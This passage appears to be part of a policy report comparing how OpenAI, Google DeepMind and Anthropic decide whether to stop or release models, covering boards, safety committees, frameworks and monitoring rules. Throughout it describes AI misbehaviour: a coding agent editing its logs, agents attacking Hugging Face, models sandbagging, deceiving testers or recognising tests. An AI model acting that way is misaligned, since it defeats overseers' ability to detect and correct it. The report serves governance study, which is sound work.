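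An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin added the denial to the article a day later and admitted that the company should have had a chance to comment before publication.

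Both accounts describe senior people responsible for separate subjects, and they differ mainly over whether that arrangement still amounts to a team. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture. This would matter if, say, the cybersecurity staff found that a model was good at breaking into computers while other staff found that it hid its mistakes. Each group might think its own result manageable, though the two together would be alarming. Still, Jain oversees all three subjects, and the SAG exists partly to consider the evidence as a whole, so the change may have done less harm than the headline suggested.

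The list of subjects is more worrying for misalignment evidence than the organisation chart is. The three subjects the spokesperson named are the capability categories that the framework tracks, and misalignment is not one of them. OpenAI has other staff who work on alignment. But unlike a tester with a cybersecurity finding, a tester who has caught a model deceiving people may not know which report the finding belongs in.

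### Advisers appointed by the person they advise

Altman, or his designate, appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which he can renew. OpenAI's stated reasons for this arrangement, continuity and fresh perspectives, are sensible. Fresh perspectives help because advisers who have spent years defending one set of tests may be slow to see what those tests miss.

The short terms also make it easy for Altman to replace a member who keeps recommending delays. He could wait for her term to end and appoint someone else, which would look like ordinary rotation to outsiders. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has no protected term either, but removing him would be conspicuous.

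The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", so a divided group can still produce a single recommendation. Suppose the SAG had seven members, and four wanted to delay a model because it sometimes deceives its testers, while the chair and two others thought better monitoring would be enough. The chair could recommend deployment with better monitoring. The SAG has to give Altman its reasons and describe any applicable risks. A good chair would surely also tell him that most members disagreed, but the framework does not require it.

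OpenAI also asks the SAG to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is good advice for most faults, since a company shouldn't shut down its research over a problem that a software patch could fix, but misalignment may be an exception. If staff do not know why a model has begun to deceive them, they cannot be confident that a targeted fix has removed the cause, and stopping may be the only option that gives them time to find out.

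### When leadership rejects the advice

Suppose the SAG finds that a new model's safeguards are too weak and recommends another month of work. Altman disagrees, accepts the remaining risk and tells his staff to release the model without the extra work. Under the framework, his decision stands unless the directors intervene. The SAG cannot appeal, and he does not have to wait for it to reconsider.

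An objector's one good argument would be that releasing a model after the SAG has found its safeguards insufficient appears to breach the framework. A model with "High" capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and the SAG is responsible for assessing whether they do. But Altman makes all final decisions, and he could reply that he had considered the SAG's assessment and found the safeguards sufficient. The framework does not clearly settle whether the objector or Altman would be right.

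Employees at least have a way to find out about the disagreement. OpenAI keeps a record of the SAG's decision and reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An employee who thinks the company has broken the framework can report it under an internal complaints policy. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it does not promise to publish the SAG's advice.

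OpenAI's directors may have a harder time learning of internal objections than Anthropic's, who automatically receive the internal criticism of a decision. OpenAI's framework gives the board's Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports, but does not require anyone to alert it when Altman overrules his advisers. Under a separate commitment from 2024, the company's leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. Those leaders' own decision is under review, so the committee's regular contact with safety staff, which OpenAI promised at the same time, is probably the better protection.

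Altman also has more freedom than Amodei when a rival behaves recklessly. OpenAI may weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without adequate ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit what OpenAI may do, but its framework still leaves the judgment with the chief executive, as it does every other judgment. Amodei might need two further approvals in such a case.

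### How the committee became independent

Altman was one of four directors on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) when the board created it. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May of that year, shortly after starting to train its next frontier model. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it, and the other two directors were Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The remaining members were five of the company's technical and policy experts, including the chief scientist and the head of security. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety procedures, and it could only make recommendations to the full board.

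Most of the committee's members worked for the company, which made it well informed but unsuited to overruling the chief executive. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that summer, while Altman was still a member.

The review ended by recommending a change to the committee itself. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, made it an independent committee of the board, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer listed.

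The committee also gained the power, "along with the full board", to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the committee could do this alone. It also suggests that the model would eventually be released, though the delay had no time limit and could last as long as the concerns did.

Version 2 of the framework, seven months later, divided the powers differently. The SSC "can review decisions" and require information, while the full board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". Altman was himself a member of the board that could reverse his decisions.

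In 2024, OpenAI said that it would build a single safety and security framework and that the SSC would approve it. That promise seems to have lapsed. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, changes to the framework go to the SAG for a recommendation and then through the standard procedure, which ends with Altman. The SSC may well be reviewing the current rewrite, but the framework does not require its approval.

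### The agreements of October 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a business under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 it turned that business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which still controls the company and owns a large share of it.

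The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan because they supervise charities in their states, and they attached conditions before agreeing not to oppose it. Not for Private Gain, a campaign group that had fought the original plan, counted 20 concessions in the final agreements in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It considered the outcome a substantial improvement but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

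One concession concerned the SSC. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said the committee would have power "to oversee and review" OpenAI's technology development and could stop the release of a new product (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). This goes further than both earlier documents because the committee no longer shares its power with the full board and can stop a release rather than only delay it.

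The California Attorney General's agreement (2025) required OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that governs the company, to limit what its directors may consider on safety and security issues, including anything to do with the SSC's decisions. On these issues, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the shareholders' financial interests.

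Suppose the committee blocks a model that would have earned $2 billion next quarter. Directors of an ordinary company might feel obliged to oppose the decision because of the lost revenue, and shareholders might sue them if they didn't. OpenAI Group's directors have a legal reason to disregard the revenue. The rule does less to restrain a director who sincerely believes that releasing the model would be good for humanity, and people who run AI companies often believe this about their models.

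It is less clear whether a release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects. Not for Private Gain wrote that the Foundation has "approval rights" over safety and security decisions. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, relaying a report by the news site TechCrunch, described the committee as having the final say on releases such as Astra's. Both descriptions could mean that no release goes ahead without approval. The Delaware statement, as reported, gives the committee the power to stop a release, which suggests that a release can proceed if the committee does not object.

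Whether the committee must approve a release or can only veto it would matter most when the committee was busy or poorly informed. If a report went unread, the model would be held back if approval were required, but released if the committee had only a veto. The veto reading fits the framework better, since the framework says that the committee "can" review decisions, not that it must.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

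The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the company's, but it oversees safety at both organisations. The Foundation can also appoint and remove the company's directors, which on paper gives the committee strong backing if it is worried about a model.

When the restructuring closed, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and Taylor chaired both. If the Foundation had wanted to punish the company's directors for ignoring a safety concern, its own directors would have had to dismiss themselves. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business.

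Delaware's attorney general had anticipated part of this objection. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation had a year to have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who did not serve on the company's board. Kolter was one, and the other seems to be Paul Christiano, whose appointment OpenAI announced on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline.

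Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. The OpenAI Foundation gave a more precise description, in which he is a director of the Foundation and a member of the SSC, but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can hear the company's directors discuss a model, but he does not share responsibility for the company's profits.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government on testing frontier models. He kept his government post but will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI.

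His appointment makes the committee much better at judging misalignment evidence. Unlike the busy boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, a committee that includes Kolter and Christiano can read the test results itself and notice what is missing. Anthropic's trustees depend more on outside reviewers.

He is also more alarmed in public than company directors usually are. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, while stressing that these were subjective estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He listed "slowing development as necessary" among the things a developer could do about it.

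One committee member cannot halt anything alone. The three directors who joined Kolter on the committee in 2024 were all on the company's board when the restructuring closed. Outsiders also know little about how the committee argues. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents when Christiano joined, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of its response. Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but so far outsiders can verify little about the committee's deliberations.

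### Training and internal use

The power to stop a release would come too late to prevent much of the harm a misaligned model could do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which could happen without any committee approving a release.

According to the Delaware statement, the SSC may oversee and review the development of OpenAI's technology, which plainly includes training, but its power to stop something applies to releases. The agreements also let it demand safety measures short of a halt, and a strict enough measure might amount to a pause in training. But OpenAI could reasonably argue that because the committee was given an explicit power to stop releases, it has no such power over research.

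The full board is a more secure route. The framework lets it reverse "a decision" and does not limit this to releases, so it could presumably reverse a decision to continue a training run or to let staff use a new agent. But the board would have to know about the decision, and boards do not usually hear about each new internal tool. OpenAI also wrote the clause when it had one main board, and the framework does not make clear whether "the Board" now means the Foundation's board or the company's. Since the Foundation can replace the company's directors, its board would probably prevail after some delay.

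Lena's whole problem was delay. If she worked at OpenAI, the SAG might have reviewed her coding agent before the engineers got it, provided the agent was a big enough advance. Her discovery would also matter, because the framework lists tamper-proof logs among the possible safeguards against a misaligned model, and an agent that edits its log has defeated such a safeguard. OpenAI promises that if it has reasonable evidence that its safeguards are failing, it will check the information and review whether they are still sufficient, but it does not promise to turn the agent off in the meantime.

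She would probably do better to report an incident. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI has a response plan for AI safety incidents, and employees can trigger it by raising a concern. Staff assess how serious the incident is and notify the appropriate teams, and response teams can "take action to mitigate and contain" it. This is the closest thing to an emergency power in OpenAI's published rules. It could be a strong one if those teams may shut down an agent before explaining themselves to Altman, but OpenAI's description of the teams doesn't specify whether they can.

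The company's newer practices are more promising. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described a monitoring system, announced in August 2026, that is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The system needs a lot of extra computing, about 20% according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September, OpenAI published guidelines recommending that such alerts reach someone on call and automatically pause the affected run before it does harm.

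An automatic pause would reverse the default under which Lena lost ten days. But OpenAI wrote those guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and said they did not cover internal deployment. Lena's engineers were already using their agent, so the guidelines would not have stopped it.

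## Who decides at Google DeepMind and other developers?

A committee at Google DeepMind, the Launch Review forum, approves the release of its models. For models that have crossed a capability threshold, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also requires an "appropriate governance function" to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Google does not identify this function, so it may be the same forum, another committee or a single executive. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI name the posts whose holders decide.

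The lab is also part of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. The lab's head reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both companies, and Pichai answers to Alphabet's board. More people could therefore stop a model, or insist on keeping it running, than at a smaller developer.

### Four committees

In April 2025, Dragan and colleagues described two Google committees that give safety advice inside Google DeepMind. The AGI Safety Council studies the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and recommends safety measures. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the lab and its chief AGI scientist, led it. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's published AI Principles and advises the teams doing the work. Its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and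 Helen King, then senior director of responsibility.

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes the other two committees. The Launch Review forum "approves model releases", while applications built on the models, such as a new feature in the Chrome browser, go through separate reviews. The AGI Futures Council, made up of Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including priorities for technical safety.

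According to these descriptions, only the Launch Review forum can make decisions, and only about releases. The AGI Futures Council includes the most powerful people, but it discusses broad subjects, including scientific "moonshots" and international standards. It would be an unusual place to raise a specific incident, such as a coding agent editing its logs. Still, directors who have spent time on the subject would probably understand a warning about a particular model more quickly than those who have not.

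These descriptions may be out of date. Google reorganised the lab in August 2026 and then moved King's staff to another part of the company, so the two advisory councils may have new chairs or different duties.

### Hassabis steps back

For most of the lab's history, anyone who wanted to stop a model would have had to convince Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was becoming chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over running it and now reports directly to Pichai. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, noted that the restructuring followed model delays and several senior departures.

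Kavukcuoglu is responsible for Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, according to Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*. He has worked at the lab for 13 years and is well qualified to judge technical evidence, but a halt would interrupt his research and hurt his products. Jared Kaplan has a similar conflict of interest at Anthropic, but he needs the chief executive's agreement to proceed. Google has published no rule that requires Kavukcuoglu to get a colleague's agreement.

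Hassabis will continue to advise on models and research. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he may keep a good deal of real authority despite giving up most of his formal authority. If he told Pichai that a model was dangerous, Pichai would presumably listen. A researcher with worrying evidence could therefore still reasonably take it to Hassabis, but Hassabis could only pass it on with his recommendation.

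### How Google accepts a risk

Version 3.1 of the framework took effect on 17 April 2026 and was still the latest version Google DeepMind listed at the end of July. It describes a five-step process. Staff identify the risks a model might pose, test whether it has the abilities to cause them, apply safeguards, and estimate how much risk remains. Someone then determines whether that risk is acceptable.

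The tests compare the model with two sets of thresholds, a lower one for "significant" harm and a higher one for "severe" harm. At the higher level, staff must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some thresholds cover misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and others cover automated AI research and misalignment.

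If a model reaches a threshold in the second group, Google cannot release it or use it internally for high-risk work until the governance function determines that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is a good default because the restrictions stay in place if the function is too busy or divided to decide. Unlike OpenAI's published rules on its safety committee, Google's framework clearly requires approval first.

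The standard for approval is much less clear. Google requires an "acceptable" level of risk without defining it, and concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Some judgment is unavoidable, since nobody can yet calculate the probability that a model will sabotage its developer. But a loose standard makes it more important to know who applies it. With a precise standard, outsiders could check a decision without knowing who made it. They can't do that with Google's standard, and they can't ask the decider to explain either, because Google hasn't named one.

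When assessing misuse risk, Google's reviewers may also treat a rival's comparable but less protected model as evidence that a release adds little danger. Unlike Anthropic, which requires two extra approvals when such reasoning plays a major role, Google requires none.

Google's list of factors for judging misalignment safeguards on a model's use does not include rivals' models. This omission makes sense because a rival's untrustworthy model does not make Google's own model less likely to tamper with Google's code.

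### What needs no approval

The governance function does not have to approve further training. For a model at one of the misalignment or research thresholds, the framework requires acceptance of the remaining risk "only for external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, not further development". Google requires adequate protection against theft before it develops such a model further, though it may decide that its existing security is good enough. A researcher who thinks a partly trained model is deceiving its testers can object, but the framework does not require anyone to approve the rest of the training run.

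Most internal use is exempt too. Google defines high-risk internal deployment as use by employees that could enable a severe threat, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. Exempting routine uses like summarising a meeting saves senior reviewers' time, but the framework does not specify who decides whether a particular use is high-risk. An engineer might describe a tool as a coding assistant while her colleague calls it the beginning of automated research, and only the second description would lead to a review.

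Google also treats any model below all the thresholds as acceptable to develop and deploy, on the grounds that it lacks the abilities to contribute much to serious harm. This is reasonable if the tests are accurate. But a model that deliberately did badly on them would score below the thresholds, and the governance function would have nothing to decide.

Google carries out a full risk assessment before the first external release of a new model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningfully greater abilities that could undermine the reasons for having accepted the risk. But retraining can change what a model tends to do without making it more capable, so a version that was considerably less honest but no more capable would not trigger a new full assessment. Google may revise its risk assessments in response to incidents after release, so it might still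 catch the problem later.

Google can also give a model to a few trusted testers without a full assessment if the governance function finds that the risk would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a threshold. This condition is sensible because it makes reviewers assume the worst about a model that staff have not fully tested. Limited releases are becoming more important to Google. In September 2026 it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported.

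### The names Google removed

Google used to be more specific about who approved what. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy of the 2025 framework, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). Under it, staff drew up a response plan when a model reached an "alert threshold", an early warning that the model might soon cross a more serious threshold. Google's governance bodies then had to review and approve the plan. The framework gave three examples: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

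The wording ("such as" and "and/or") left open which council would handle a given plan, but it suggested that Legg's council could do more than advise. That council also had the separate job of periodically reviewing how the lab was carrying out the framework. A response plan could put deployment or further development "on hold" until adequate safeguards were ready, though Google did not promise to halt anything.

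By version 3.1 of its framework, Google had removed the names of the councils and the reference to putting work on hold. Staff still respond to an alert with a plan, but the framework no longer specifies who approves it. The plan may reset the alert threshold if the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the more serious level. Adjusting a threshold that triggers too early is reasonable, but someone outside the development team should have to sign off on the change.

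Google's rules did improve in another respect. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) described mandatory approval of a safety case before the general release of models with dangerous capabilities that people might misuse. Version 3.1 of the framework extends mandatory approval to some uses inside the company, though Google now discloses less about who gives it.

Version 3.1 added a three-sentence section on governance. In it, Google describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive", with clearly defined responsibilities at every level. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalating a problem, but does not name a council, officer or board.

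A researcher at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, reviewed the update in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The researcher viewed the update favourably overall, particularly its new lower thresholds and stronger security, but called the governance section thin and criticised Google for not explaining "who can block a deployment" or what happens when internal teams disagree. The researcher also noted that Google may involve outside experts "as needed" but does not specifically commit to doing so, whereas Anthropic has promised external review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions.

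Google could have named a post as the decider, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Officer. If it had named Hassabis himself in April, the framework would have been wrong by August. Google might also want different bodies to handle different deployments, which would explain the word "appropriate", but a short list of which body handles which kind of deployment would have been enough. The responsibilities are probably well defined in internal documents, and a Google employee may know whom to approach. But outsiders can't check whether the right person made a decision or whether somebody more senior reversed it.

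### Could a council stop a model?

The framework gives no council the power to stop a model against the wishes of Kavukcuoglu or Pichai, or of Hassabis when he ran the lab. The Launch Review forum comes closest. Its job is to approve releases, so if it refused to approve one that Kavukcuoglu wanted, the model should stay unreleased. But no rule in the framework prevents a senior executive from overruling the forum, replacing its members or asking it to reconsider until it agrees.

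The AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council have less leverage. As described in 2025, they recommend and advise, so an executive who disagreed could proceed anyway. A public resignation by Legg would embarrass Google, and the prospect of one might give his council more influence than its written role suggests. A less famous chair would have much less of this influence.

Alphabet's board could overrule Pichai under ordinary corporate governance, as any company's board can overrule its chief executive. The safety framework does not give the board this power or require anyone to tell the directors about a disputed model. It also does not require them to disregard what a halt would cost shareholders, a duty OpenAI's directors do have. A director who wanted to stop Google's best model would therefore have to persuade colleagues who could weigh that cost.

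The opposite dispute could also arise if Kavukcuoglu decided that a model was unsafe for internal use after thousands of engineers elsewhere in Google had come to rely on it. He could presumably halt work in his own lab, but his superior, Pichai, who must also consider Google's search and cloud businesses, might have to decide whether the rest of Google stopped using the model. The framework gives the head of the lab no explicit right to withdraw a model that other divisions want to keep.

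### The people who gather the evidence

At the end of August 2026, news came out that Google was moving about 90 people who assess its models out of DeepMind. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that in early September the AI responsibility team would join Global Affairs, which handles Google's lobbying and public policy. Some people inside Google worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models.

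King leads the team and was by then a vice-president. According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news article drawing on a Quartz report, she replied that the team's work would not change and that it would keep its access to Google DeepMind, its computing resources and its staff numbers. Google said it was bringing its safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence over models and products.

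Google could have a point, because testers who report to the person launching a model are under pressure to find it safe, and moving them out of his department might relieve some of that pressure. But they moved to a lobbying department, which also has a stake in the results, because a frightening finding about Gemini could be awkward in talks with regulators. The legal or internal audit departments would have been less conflicted. The move also makes King's assurance about access more important, since testers outside the lab cannot gather much evidence if its engineers stop answering their questions.

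The change may matter less for misalignment than for other risks. Darth Sahara says the team tests whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies users' behaviour and the psychological effects of chatbots. If the researchers who test for deception stayed in the lab, they are still close to the models and still depend on Kavukcuoglu.

At Google, a lot would depend on how somebody had classified Lena's coding agent months earlier. If the agent helped to automate AI research and its model had reached one of Google's misalignment thresholds, the governance function would have accepted a written risk assessment before the engineers got the agent. Lena's finding of 31 log edits in 1,000 runs would be good evidence that the assessment was wrong. Staff could revise it, and if there was a safety case, any material change would go back to the governance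 function for review. But the framework does not require Google to switch the agent off during that review.

If the agent counted as an ordinary internal tool, nobody would have had to accept its risk. Lena would have no approval to challenge and would need to find someone willing to reopen the question. Legg's council would be a natural place to start, since it exists to recommend safety measures. Google has not published how its internal escalation procedures work, so it is unclear whether she would get an answer within hours or wait as long as the ten days she waited at her old company.

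### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have also published safety frameworks. METR (2025) included all four in its comparison of developers' policies in March 2025, when xAI's was still a draft, and again in the December 2025 edition. The table marks their entries "not checked", which does not mean "not published". The companies' current frameworks may well name a decider, an advisory body or a role for the board.

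### The developers compared

| Developer | Gathers evidence | Recommends | Decides | Can overrule | Can stop work in an emergency | Default if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Specialist staff | Specialist staff, with internal critics | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must also approve if rivals' conduct plays a major role | Board, under its general authority | Not published | A new release waits for approval; existing use continues |
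| OpenAI | Testing staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | Board; its Safety and Security Committee can stop a release | Response teams can "contain" an incident, but whether they can shut down a model is not published | Development stops at the "Critical" level until OpenAI specifies safeguards; internal use below that level generally continues |
| Google DeepMind | Staff in the lab and in Global Affairs | AGI Safety Council; Responsibility and Safety Council | Launch Review forum for releases; an unnamed "governance function" for remaining risk | Alphabet's board, under its general authority; no procedure published | Not published | At a threshold, release and high-risk internal use wait for approval; training continues |
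| Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the people who find evidence of misalignment cannot stop the work, and the published rules do not clearly let anyone stop it first and justify the decision afterwards. All three are better prepared to withhold a new model than to switch off one their own staff are using, because their rules are written around launches, which have a date and a list of required approvers. If an agent starts misbehaving weeks into internal use, no approval decision is scheduled, so somebody has to notice the problem, find the right executive and persuade them to act. OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models comes closest to stopping work automatically, but only a capability finding triggers it.

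The developers could fix much of this by copying one another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published commitments and found the widest gap in risk governance, where the median score was 20% but the best commitments already in use would have earned 75%. It suggested that governance is easier to improve than risk analysis because other industries offer established models. Within the AI industry, Google could name who decides, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. OpenAI could automatically send safety staff's objections to its directors, as Anthropic does, and Anthropic could require approval before high-risk internal use, as Google does. However, none of the three has a clear emergency power that the others could copy, and Lena needed one on the Monday she found the log edits.

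## What finding about a model's alignment would oblige anyone to stop?

None of the safety frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind names an alignment finding that would by itself require a halt to training, internal deployment or release. If a tester proved that a model lies to its supervisors in one run out of ten, the people who ordinarily decide would still choose the response. OpenAI has come closest to an exception with the training and testing rules it announced in August and September 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Those rules depend on what a model does as well as what it can do, but OpenAI published them outside its Preparedness Framework.

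### What the frameworks ask for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the fullest description of what would count as safe enough. Its entry for misaligned AI in "high-stakes settings" covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act alone and deceive people well enough to make serious sabotage plausible. Serious sabotage here means an act that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For now, Anthropic thinks this danger applies mostly inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

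A developer with such a system should make "a strong argument" that it will not commit this kind of sabotage. At first the argument can be simple, because a weak model could not carry out the sabotage. Later, the developer would probably need to combine several kinds of support, such as code review that limits the model's opportunities, monitoring of its internal use, tests showing that it cannot sabotage anything unnoticed, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive.

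But Anthropic wrote this standard as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It expects to meet the standard but "cannot make guarantees", because models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. Its commitment is therefore weakest when a model has become good at fooling its testers, which is when a firm rule would be most useful.

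The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February would not have obliged it to stop over misalignment alone. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied that promise to models "capable of causing catastrophic harm", so a deceptive model without dangerous abilities would not have triggered it.

OpenAI defines two kinds of alignment finding in its Preparedness Framework. "Sandbagging" means performing differently on safety tests than in real conditions, for instance by hiding an ability. "Undermining safeguards" includes deceiving supervisors, colluding with the AI systems that monitor the model, and planting weaknesses in safety code. The definitions cover a model's propensity to do these things as well as its ability. OpenAI lists both as Research Categories, which it studies but which do not meet its criteria for full tracking.

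If a model sandbags, OpenAI's listed response is to find a test that overcomes this or to assume the model is as capable as a cautious upper estimate suggests. If a model undermines safeguards, OpenAI's case for those safeguards must hold up despite that tendency, but only if the model also has "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI calls these "potential" responses, which weakens them a little further. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the company for never stating how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so staff could argue for a long time about whether they were robust.

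Google DeepMind puts misalignment and automated AI research in the same group of thresholds. This makes some sense, because a model that does AI research with little supervision has the best opportunities to sabotage it. But a model reaches one of these thresholds through its abilities, and its honesty matters only afterwards, when staff estimate the remaining risk and somebody decides whether to accept it.

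### Why alignment makes a difficult trigger

To use a capability as a trigger, a company describes an ability, builds tests for it, chooses a score that suggests the model has it, and attaches a consequence. One of OpenAI's definitions of "Critical" self-improvement is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. If a model reaches that level, development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. People could disagree about whether a model had reached it, but they would be using the same definition.

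OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible way to cause harm and be measurable by tests, and the harm must be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Measurement is a particular problem for deception.

One success can prove an ability. If a model breaks into a well-defended network without help, it can break into well-defended networks. A tendency is much harder to rule out, because a model that behaves well in 400 runs might misbehave in the next one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent deletes a backup and hides it once in every 1,000 runs. The chance that 400 test runs show nothing is

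0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

so two audits in three would miss the problem completely. If staff then ran the agent 10,000 times a day, they could expect about ten deletions a day. For an act that happens once in 10,000 runs, testers would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A low rate in testing is therefore not very reassuring if a single case could be a disaster.

The rate also depends on the test. A model might never hide anything when its task is easy, but often hide things when honesty means admitting failure. If a company had to halt when the rate reached 1%, its testers would be under pressure to choose easier tasks, which they could do without falsifying any results.

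Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. If testers see misconduct in a share *p* of all runs, the rate when the model does not suspect a test is

*p* / (1 − *r*)

An observed rate of 3% would mean a real rate of 6% if the model recognises half its tests, and 30% if it recognises nine in ten. Testers can estimate this share, *r*, for instance by reading the model's reasoning, but a model may not write down every suspicion that it is being tested. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's September guidelines recommended tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block progress. Such a threshold is useful because it would stop the work once the test became unreliable, without waiting for proof that the model was misaligned.

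Capability thresholds let a company avoid much of this difficulty by assuming the worst about a model's intentions. If the model cannot sabotage the company without being noticed, its intentions matter much less. OpenAI's cautious estimate for models that sandbag follows the same reasoning. This is a good argument for capability thresholds while models are fairly weak.

Anthropic expects the risk to become harder to rule out as models improve, and a developer would then also need evidence about a model's tendencies. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic warns that AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, so developers should consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence. Someone would then have to judge the model's alignment directly, and none of the three frameworks has a rule for what must happen if they conclude that the model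 is misaligned.

Still, a company can write a rule about misbehaviour without precisely measuring a model's tendency to misbehave. For example, any agent caught hiding an unauthorised action could lose its access until a named person restores it. Nobody would need to estimate how often the agent does this or work out why. False alarms would take up some of the engineers' time, but the rule would be easy to apply.

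OpenAI adopted something similar in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, which have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If the teams can't, they are "expected to pause the activity".

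This is a much better default than the one in the company's safety framework, because doubt leads to a pause. At first it covered training and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, used tools. OpenAI also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. But a model could lie to its users many times without crossing a security boundary, and staff might have no duty to pause it. "Expected" is also weaker than "required", though a team that ignored the alarm would at least have to explain why.

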